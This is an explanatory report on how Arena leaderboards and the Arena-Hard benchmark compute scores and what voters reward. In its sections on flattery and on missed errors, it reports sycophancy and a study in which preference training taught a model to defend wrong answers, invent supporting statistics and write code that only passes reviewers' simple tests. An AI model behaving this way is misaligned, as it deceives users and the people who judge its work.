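The main analysis left out ties, which were more common between related models than between unrelated ones. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

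Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the researchers added.

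The same researchers also tested the bus example with four judge models, which can compare three answers at once, and collected 138,400 comparisons. Adding a near-copy of one answer took choices mainly from the original and raised the other answer's odds of being chosen over the original by about 10%. The effect was smaller and less certain when they compared choices within the same prompt, so part of it may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

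### The list of competitors can change the order

Adding or removing a model can also change which of two others ranks higher, because it changes their average win rates. When every pair of models has the same number of battles, a Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. A higher score always means a higher expected win rate against the same field, so the model with the higher average win rate gets the higher score.

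The Borda count is a voting rule that works this way, ranking each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit follows this rule even when the votes come from people with different preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof based on the equality of expected and actual wins. Both works concern reward models, but the mathematics is the same for chat models.

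In an invented example, model A writes briefly and model B writes at length. A beats B in 55% of battles, so with only these two on the leaderboard, A leads by 35 points. B's developer then adds C, a weaker model that also writes at length, and every pair battles equally often.

| Model | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 58% | 56.5% |
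| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 42% | 20% | – | 31% |

B now leads A by 29 points, although A still wins most of its battles against each rival and voters' preferences between A and B have not changed. B gained points from an opponent that it beats easily. Collecting more votes would only confirm the new order.

On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, adding one model usually matters much less. But near-copies are common because developers release many sizes and versions, and each copy makes its style of answer a larger part of the field. Arena's correction for uneven sampling stops frequently shown pairs from counting too much, but it does not remove this effect because each listed model still counts as a separate opponent.

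Oyarhoseini and colleagues took real data on 64 models and removed the model whose absence would disrupt the rankings most, along with its battles, which made up 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring an ordinary model should disrupt the rankings less.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count can reward a compromise that few people strongly dislike over a distinctive answer that some people love and others reject. A model that a minority of users like best can therefore rank below one that is no user's first choice.

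Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show how much disagreement a single ranking can hide. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, so someone in the minority who tries the top three finds only the models they like least. They also construct a second population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c but every pair of models gets the same result as before, so a Bradley-Terry fit cannot distinguish the two populations.

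Arena would need to use several votes from the same person to tell them apart. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a ranking method that does this and tries to place at least one suitable model near the top for every large group of users. In experiments based on Arena data, it represented such groups better than the Bradley-Terry ranking did.

### Voters became harder to please

Arena combines votes from different months, during which voters' standards may have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested for such a change with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each battle were fixed versions, either dated releases or models with published weights, so any trend in the votes on the same pair had to come mainly from the voters, their prompts or the website.

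For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall share of 17.1%. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts did not seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers allowed for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length. The rise also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the records identified voters only by network address and did not include the prompts. The researchers could not tell whether people had raised their standards or had become better at noticing faults.

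Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. Among decisive votes, the stronger model's share showed no monthly trend from January to August 2024, though the uncertainty allows for a total change of up to about 2 percentage points in either direction. The evidence for stability covers only 2024. During 2023, the share fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May level, but there were far fewer votes then.

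This makes the share of "both are bad" votes a poor measure of progress. A typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in the first of those months and in slightly more, 20.6%, in the second, because they came to expect more as models improved.

The researchers found that unchanged models can help correct for this. They estimated the monthly trend from battles that did not involve a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes across 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. On its separate leaderboard for AI agents, Arena now uses a set of established models to keep scores comparable between releases, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

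Voters' rising standards can also affect ordinary Arena scores if "both are bad" counts as a tie. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of its decisive battles against a rival, meaning those where voters pick a winner. If 70% of all their battles are decisive, it leads by about 83 points. If voters then reject both answers more often and only 56% are decisive, the lead shrinks to about 66 points, even though neither model has changed and the first still wins two-thirds of the decisive battles.

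Scores from different months are also hard to compare for other reasons. Arena has to choose a constant to add to every score. In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, it set the constant by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. The competing models change, and so do the rules for counting votes, which Arena has logged since July 2025. A model that falls from 1,510 to 1,500 over six months has therefore not necessarily become worse, and a new model with 1,510 is not necessarily better than one that had 1,500 in the spring. It is better to compare two models using scores from the same day's leaderboard, because Arena calculates those together.

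### Which differences survive

Large gaps on the same leaderboard are convincing. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Granite 4.1 8B by 222 points. Chance could not plausibly explain that lead, and in the 2024 data the correction for related models never moved a score by more than 8 points. Arena's voters clearly preferred Carbon overall, even if the predicted win rate of 78% is not exact.

Carbon's 34-point lead over the model in fifteenth place is too large to attribute to chance if both have a few thousand votes. The lead is less robust to changes in the set of competing models, and a different mix of users could reverse it. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon is better treated as a tie for first unless both models have tens of thousands of votes.

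## What do the voters reward?

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's visitors vote anonymously, so the best clue to who they are is what they ask. The battles that the platform published in July 2025 took place between 17 April and 25 July. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, recent prompts came in more than 100 languages, and slightly over half were in English, compared with 77% in January 2024. A prompt can belong to several of these categories:

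| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| More than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long prompt | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Maths | 6.9% |

Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted the same release by topic in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) and found that about 30% of prompts concerned software development or AI. This suggests that developers and AI specialists are heavily overrepresented compared with the general public. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) likewise describes the audience of such voting sites as mostly tech enthusiasts.

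The mix of voters matters because a user's profession influences which models they prefer. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in more than 100,000 battles on Showdown, a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, and found that topic alone did not explain it. Lawyers mostly wanted help with drafting, while people in science and engineering mostly wanted problems solved.

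By spring 2024, 316,372 people had cast 749,205 votes on Arena, according to LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*. The median voter cast one vote, and the most active cast 591. Frequent voters did not seem to distort the results. When LMSYS gave every voter equal weight, the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 70B changed only from 54.1% to 54.3%.

Repeated prompts are common too, but they also have little effect. About 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles against five leading models were duplicates, and removing them changed its win rate by at most 1.4 percentage points against any opponent. In the 2025 data, visitors asked 205 times how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular question for exposing models' mistakes.

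Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". The two replies were often almost the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for all prompts. Jung and colleagues regard these choices as largely arbitrary. If so, the votes favour no particular model and only pull the scores slightly closer together. If the voters did have a reason, it was probably the manner of the reply, since a greeting has almost no content to judge.

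### Harder questions, different winners

Llama 3 70B rose quickly on Arena's English leaderboard after its release in April 2024, and LMSYS investigated why. It counted how many of seven difficulty criteria, such as specificity and technical accuracy, each prompt met. Against the three leading models, Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s on the easiest prompts to the low 40s on the hardest. It did best at brainstorming and creative writing, and worst at tasks with narrower answers, such as maths and translation. Its overall rank therefore depended heavily on how many of the users' requests were easy and open-ended.

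Rankings based on the 2025 votes also depend on topic. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately on 53 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

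The length of a conversation also matters. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 release came after an earlier vote in the same session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in these later votes than in first votes, and Google's Gemini models did worse.

Arena publishes separate rankings partly to show such differences. Its Hard category covers about a third of prompts. In November 2025 it added Arena Expert, which keeps only the 5.5% of prompts with the most specificity and depth of reasoning. On the same day, it introduced eight occupational leaderboards, including ones for software, medicine and healthcare, legal and government work, and business and finance.

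A language model sorts the prompts into categories and makes some mistakes. LMArena tested the model that labels hard prompts against the judgments of four stronger models. The labeling model identified only 60% of the prompts that at least two of the four rated hard, and 79% of the prompts it labeled hard met that standard.

The word "expert" describes the prompt, and Arena does not verify the voter's qualifications. Someone who asks a precise question about drug interactions may be a pharmacist or may have copied the question from an exam.

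In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models. Two models that were almost level in the general ranking were far apart in the expert one:

| Model | General score | Expert score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

The 105-point gap on expert prompts gives Opus an expected win rate of about 65%, compared with 49% on general prompts. Models that reason at length before answering, which Arena calls thinking models, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. But Opus 4.5 gained more without extended thinking than with it.

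Small differences between general and expert scores may be due to chance. Expert prompts are only 5.5% of the total, so a model's expert confidence interval is roughly four times as wide as its general one, about ±21 instead of ±5. Opus's gain is far too large to be due to chance, but Grok's loss is near the limit of what chance could explain.

Arena attributes the wider gaps to expert voters' higher standards. But harder prompts could also widen the gaps with ordinary voters, because weaker models make more visible mistakes on them. The expert category selects both demanding prompts and the people who write them, so we can't tell from its votes which explanation is right.

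### Separating style from content

In 2024, many regular users of the models were puzzled that Claude ranked so low on Arena and OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini so high. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* offered the explanation that voters tended to prefer longer and more elaborately formatted answers, which helped GPT-4o mini. The Arena team introduced style control to estimate this effect and remove it from the scores.

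The first step is to measure four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. The program then compares the two answers in a battle on each feature:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. The program then puts the four features on a common scale so that their effects are comparable.

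Finally, the four differences go into the regression as correction terms of the kind Arena also uses for position on the screen:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each γ (gamma) is the estimated effect of one feature. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths would predict, the γ for length rises, and models that write long answers get less credit for those wins.

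LMSYS published the four coefficients. Multiplying each by 173.7 converts it to Arena points, here for a difference of one standard deviation in the feature:

| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent lead | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 points | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 points | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 points | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 points | 50.5% |

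Length had by far the largest effect. Without style control, a model whose answers were longer by this amount in every battle would gain 43 points, more than the 34 points that separated first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

Long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers.

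The correction moved several well-known models a long way. These are their ranks before and after, at a time when models with overlapping intervals could share a place:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

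The two small models fell furthest, which suggests that their developers had given their answers a style more polished than the content. The very top of the table hardly changed, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first.

Style control began as an optional view, and by August 2025 it was the usual setting for chat. Arena found that the style coefficients for chat had been fairly stable over time. It made an exception for its new leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and the team wanted to study the effect first. Scale AI makes a similar correction on Showdown and also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

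### When style is part of the answer

Style control can overcorrect. Explaining a maths answer step by step makes it longer, but may also make it more accurate and easier to follow. The regression still attributes part of such a win to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. For example, showing the same answer to different voters with and without headings would isolate the effect of headings on votes, though it would not show whether voters were right to care about them.

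For many tasks, style is hard to separate from content. A tenant who needs a polite but firm letter to a landlord is asking for a tone, and a rambling order makes the letter worse even if the facts are right. Arena has since written that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", because a chat model has to communicate well. It is more concerned that good presentation can hide errors.

Voters also disagree about which style is best. Jung and colleagues looked at maths battles in which voters picked a winner even though both answers were correct, and used a language model to label how each answer explained the solution. Half of the winning answers were notably concise, and 48% added context beyond a minimal answer. Both preferences are reasonable, but a single coefficient for length describes only the average voter.

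In other respects, style control removes too little, because it corrects only for the features someone has chosen to count. If an answer wins votes by being more confident, charming or flattering than its rival, without using more words or headings, that advantage stays in the score.

### Friendliness and flattery

The Arena team noticed early that voters might like a friendly tone. When LMSYS analyzed Llama 3, it found that the model's answers were more excited and conversational than its rivals', and that these traits were slightly more common in the battles Llama 3 won.

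In April 2025 the team measured tone directly. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Against a neutral answer, these tones won as follows:

| Tone of the answer | Win rate against a neutral answer |
|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% |
| Positive | 58.6% |
| Negative | 36.1% |
| Very negative | 54.0% |

Very negative answers do surprisingly well with voters. Arena suggests this is because some visitors asked for them, with prompts such as "roast me."

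These raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. The team therefore added tone and emoji count to the style-control regression. Positive tones still helped and neutral and negative ones still hurt, but every tone coefficient was less than a fifth of the length coefficient. Emojis made almost no difference. With the new correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Like the original style control, this analysis is observational, and a positive tone may accompany better answers in ways the regression does not capture.

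Cheerfulness is mostly a matter of taste, but flattery can do harm. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them, whether or not they are right, sycophancy. A tenant who is wrong about the law may prefer the model that agrees, and then send the landlord a baseless threat.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites some experimental evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or wordy. One of the cited works, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), found more sycophancy in a model trained to be helpful and showed that the model could mislead people. The researchers had told the model to deceive in that second experiment, so the result shows that people are vulnerable to such answers, but not how often ordinary models mislead people in this way.

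In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it was overly flattering and agreeable (Storyboard18, 2025). People who dislike flattery in a product they use every day may still vote for a pleasant reply in a single battle. A compliment can seem natural once but become irritating or suspicious when the model compliments every idea. Most Arena votes come from short conversations, so they are poorly suited to detecting this reaction.

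OpenAI then faced the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was cold, and made the model warmer, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). In December 2025 it let users choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, headers and lists. Arena's corrections measure several of these features. No single setting had satisfied everyone, so an average preference for any of these features is a weak guide to what a particular person wants.

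### Do voters notice mistakes?

The Arena team's early evidence was fairly reassuring. Chiang and colleagues gave a sample of battles to experts, who checked the answers with a search engine. The experts agreed with the original voters 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the pair of models. Two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable when a prompt has no correct answer, but the team attributed most of the remaining gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

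Maths problems allow a stricter test, because an answer is right or wrong. Jung and colleagues selected 2,143 battles from the 2025 votes over problems with a definite solution. They had two language models check the answers and kept only the battles on which both agreed. In 67% of these battles, both answers were correct. In 23%, only one was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Voters tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

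So voters did much better than chance, but they failed to reward the only correct answer about one time in four. Even in maths, more than twice as many votes depended on the explanation, the layout or chance as on one model being right and the other wrong. When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, and those votes made up about 38% of all the maths battles in the sample. Votes for the only correct answer made up 17%.

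Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about disputed political or historical matters, and 6% of the answers took a side. In the 81 decisive battles where only one answer took a side, that answer won 54% of the time, with an interval from 44% to 65%. The sample is too small to show a preference for either kind of answer, but it gives no evidence that voters reward balance.

Missed errors become more serious when developers train models on human preferences. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and used it to train Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on questions about long passages. For each question, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge whether the model was right. Judges could read the passage, had three minutes to decide and received a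 bonus for being correct.

After the training, the judges' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the model gave correct answers barely more often. It had mainly become better at defending wrong answers. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% afterwards.

Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other training signals. One was a reward model built from human judgments of the same kind of reading task. The other, for programming, rewarded the model if its code passed two simple tests, which imitated how the human reviewers checked programs.

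| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, so its mistakes were easy to see. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a judge cited statistics the model had made up as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that reviewers thought to run.

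Lack of effort does not explain the result. The people judging the reading task used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly the reward rather than the training method.

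The experiment used a small model from 2023 and two difficult tasks, so its percentages may not apply to current models. The judges also assessed one answer at a time, while an Arena voter sees two and can tell from a contradiction between them that at least one is wrong. But the judges were paid to find errors and had the source text, advantages that most Arena visitors lack.

### Scoring the facts separately

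Arena now tries to measure errors directly. On 14 July 2026, it launched an optional setting for its text and search leaderboards that combines human votes with fact-checking (Arena, 2026).

The check starts with a random sample of battles. A program breaks both answers in each battle into separate claims and keeps the factual ones that someone could verify on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance does not. AI search agents then look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims it has already established as true or false, so that about 90% of the claims rated at 90% should be true.

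Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. If the averages are p_A and p_B, the factuality result for A is:

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

A result of 0.5 is a tie, and a result near 1 is a clear win for A. The constant T controls how large a difference in accuracy must be to count as a clear win. Arena set T so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes do.

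Many answers contain nothing to check, so Arena needs rules for those cases:

| Checkable claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers contain some | The more accurate answer wins, by more if the gap is larger |
| Only one does, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one does, and they are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither does | None; only the human vote counts |

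Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to both kinds of result, giving the votes 75% of the weight and the factuality results 25%. In a simplified case with two models, A and B, A wins 55% of the human votes, which alone would put it 35 points ahead. But B is more accurate, and A's average factuality result is only 0.40. A's combined win rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40%, or 51.25%, so its lead shrinks to about 9 points. If A's factuality result fell below 0.35, B would overtake it.

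For the launch, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Text answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, which leaves roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models were most accurate in maths and least accurate in legal and government tasks, so the tenant with the broken boiler has good reason to check any law cited in the letter.

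Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Across all models, the correlation between human preference and factuality was positive but weak.

Almost every developer's newer models scored higher with voters, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed at about the same level of factuality for a year. A rising Arena score was therefore poor evidence that a developer's models made fewer false statements.

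The factuality score counts a wrong date in an aside as heavily as an error in the main point. An answer with no checkable claims can never lose on factuality, so Arena relies on the human vote to penalise empty answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for keeping the score's weight at 25%. A detailed answer that is 90% true loses the factuality comparison to a short one that is entirely true, although most people would find the detailed answer more helpful unless the stakes were very high.

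## How is an Arena-Hard score produced?

Arena-Hard uses a judge model instead of Arena's voters and a fixed list of prompts instead of visitors' new requests. The Arena team therefore had to decide what to ask and how to tell which answer is better, choices left to visitors on the live site. It also had to decide how much more a clear win should count than a narrow one, a distinction Arena's voters cannot make.

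### Picking 500 prompts out of 200,000

The team chose the prompts with a program called BenchBuilder. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the program started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Arena. It removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text. An OpenAI model then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, such that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. A clustering algorithm used these numbers to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

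GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, checked each prompt for seven qualities and gave it one point for each quality it had. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, labelled a separate sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, and the last column below shows how common each quality was in that sample.

| Quality | What earns the point | Share of Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Asks for a well-defined result | 57.3% |
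| Domain knowledge | Needs knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Has several parts, variables or levels | 35.0% |
| Problem solving | Requires working out a solution, not reciting facts | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Calls for a creative approach | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Needs a precise and correct answer | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Relates to practical use | 87.9% |

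BenchBuilder discarded every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic whose prompts averaged fewer than five. In the labelled sample, only 17.9% of prompts had six points or more. Over 500 topics remained. The team picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that launched the test, gives the topic cutoff as an average of six.

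One prompt that passes the cut-offs in the paper asks for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video and displays the number in the output video. It earned all seven points, and its topic averaged 5.5. A question about who was president of the United States in 1975 earned four points, for specificity, domain knowledge, technical accuracy and real-world application. Its topic averaged 3.2, and both scores were below the cut-offs.

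The tenant's letter to the landlord would probably fail too. It is practical and fairly specific, but it involves little technical precision or problem solving, and a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore weak evidence about everyday writing.

The team checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels by having three other leading models label 200 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with their majority label 85.6% of the time. This shows that the labels do not depend much on one model, though no people took part in the check. Labelling all 200,000 prompts cost about $500, and the team estimated that Meta's Llama 3 70B could do it for about $45.

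Selecting prompts this way made the test somewhat better at telling models apart. Among 20 leading models, 80.5% of pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals with the chosen prompts, compared with 74.7% and 76.3% with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts. The older MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs, so most of Arena-Hard's advantage over it probably comes from using hundreds of direct comparisons rather than from choosing harder prompts.

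BenchBuilder also worked with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues ran it on 150,000 WildChat requests and drew 250 prompts from the best topics. These separated 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 75.6% for 250 random WildChat prompts.

### What the judge model does

In the original version, 0.1, the model being tested answers each of the 500 prompts once. The benchmark comes with answers from the baseline model, GPT-4-0314, which is the March 2023 release of GPT-4. The judge model, a release of GPT-4 Turbo called GPT-4-1106-preview, receives each prompt with both answers, labelled only A and B.

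The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares A and B with that answer and corrects any mistakes it finds. Next, it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, whether it is creative where the task calls for creativity, and whether it leaves out anything important. If the prompt is ambiguous, the judge should prefer a request for clarification to a guess. It ends with one of five verdicts:

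- A is significantly better
- A is slightly better
- A and B are about equal
- B is slightly better
- B is significantly better

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a folk tune in a text notation for music. The judge wrote its own tune, then compared one by GPT-4 with one by GPT-3.5 Turbo. It found no serious mistakes in either but rated GPT-4's slightly better because it had the two contrasting parts common in folk music.

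Writing its own answer first lets the judge check the models' answers against it. But if the judge's answer is wrong, for example because it made a mistake in a maths problem, it may penalise a model that solved the problem correctly.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the judge's instructions matter, using the 500 hard prompts of version 2.0 and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every setup used the same answers from two models of similar strength. In one setup, where the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning or its own answer, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the tested model's score fell by about 4 points. Yorke removed several instructions at once, so the experiment does not show which of them made the difference.

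Judge models can also favour an answer because of its position. Arena-Hard therefore has the judge compare each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counts both verdicts. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give each model one win per prompt, so the tested model would score 50.

A run requires 1,000 verdicts, two on each of 500 prompts. Li and colleagues lowered the original estimate for a run from $25 to $20, or 2 cents a verdict. Judging has since become much cheaper. In *JudgeArena* (2026), Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues paid $1.14 per 1,000 verdicts using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's judging instructions on ordinary Arena prompts.

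### The same judge, a second time

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output as consistent as possible. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers three times and got scores of 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. These differences are negligible, but many individual verdicts can change between runs while the overall score stays nearly the same.

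Yorke ran the standard instructions three times and got scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a simple scale from 0 to 100. But on average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, loss or tie) between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the tested model and 49 towards the baseline, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

Yorke deliberately chose two almost equal models, which makes close calls common. A more one-sided comparison should produce fewer changes. But even a one-point shift can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

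A developer can therefore trust Arena-Hard's total score more than its result on any one prompt. If a team searches the results for prompts on which its new model got worse, some of the differences it finds will be noise.

### From verdicts to a score

LMSYS weights the five verdicts so that large losses count more than small ones, which it found helped to separate models. In an adapted copy of the version 0.1 scoring script on Hugging Face, a "significantly better" verdict counts as three battles and a "slightly better" verdict as one. A tie counts as one battle, split evenly between the models.

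The score is the tested model's share of these battles:

score = 100 × (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ½ × ties) / (3 × strong wins + slight wins + ties + slight losses + 3 × strong losses)

Suppose two models, X and Y, each answer five prompts, and the judge compares every answer with the baseline's in both orders. Each model receives ten verdicts, which are invented here:

| | Model X | Model Y |
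|---|---|---|
| Strong wins | 3 | 0 |
| Slight wins | 2 | 6 |
| Ties | 1 | 2 |
| Slight losses | 4 | 1 |
| Strong losses | 0 | 1 |
| **Plain share of wins, with ties split** | **55%** | **70%** |
| **Arena-Hard score** | **71.9** | **58.3** |

X's three strong wins count as nine battles. Its two slight wins add two more and its tie adds half, so X scores 11.5 out of 16, or 71.9%. Y wins more often, but its one strong loss counts as three lost battles. It scores 7 out of 12, or 58.3%.

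LMSYS describes the score as a win rate against the baseline, which is misleading for a model like X. X won only 55% of its comparisons, counting the tie as half a win. The other 17 points of its score come from the extra weight on its strong wins.

Next, the script fits a Bradley-Terry model to the battles, as Arena does with human votes, and converts each strength back into a predicted win rate against the baseline. In the basic version of the test, this predicted win rate equals the model's share of its battles, because every battle involves the baseline and a single strength per model can reproduce that share exactly. X's share of 11.5 to 4.5 gives it a lead of 163 points over the baseline, which corresponds to a win rate of 71.9%. The baseline itself gets 50%.

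### Why a plain average gives a different number

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists average judgments for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Nvidia's chat model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B has an average of 0.715 there, while its published Arena-Hard score is 84.9, according to a copy of the official results in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*. Both numbers are based on GPT-4 judgments against the same baseline.

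The Stanford scale rises in steps of one-eighth. This fits a rule that gives 1 for a strong win, 0.75 for a slight win, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 for a slight loss and 0 for a strong loss, then averages the two orders. Under this rule, a model that won every comparison slightly would average 0.75, but its Arena-Hard score would be 100.

Many combinations of verdicts could produce both of Nemotron's numbers. One is 280 strong wins, 448 slight wins, 145 ties, 106 slight losses and 21 strong losses. Averaging these on an evenly spaced scale gives 0.715. Counting each win as a full win and each loss as a full loss raises this to 80.1%. Also counting each strong verdict three times raises it to 84.9%.

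The same two steps move other models away from 50 in both directions:

| Model | Stanford average, times 100 | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 79.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Yi-Lightning | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.0 | 41.5 |

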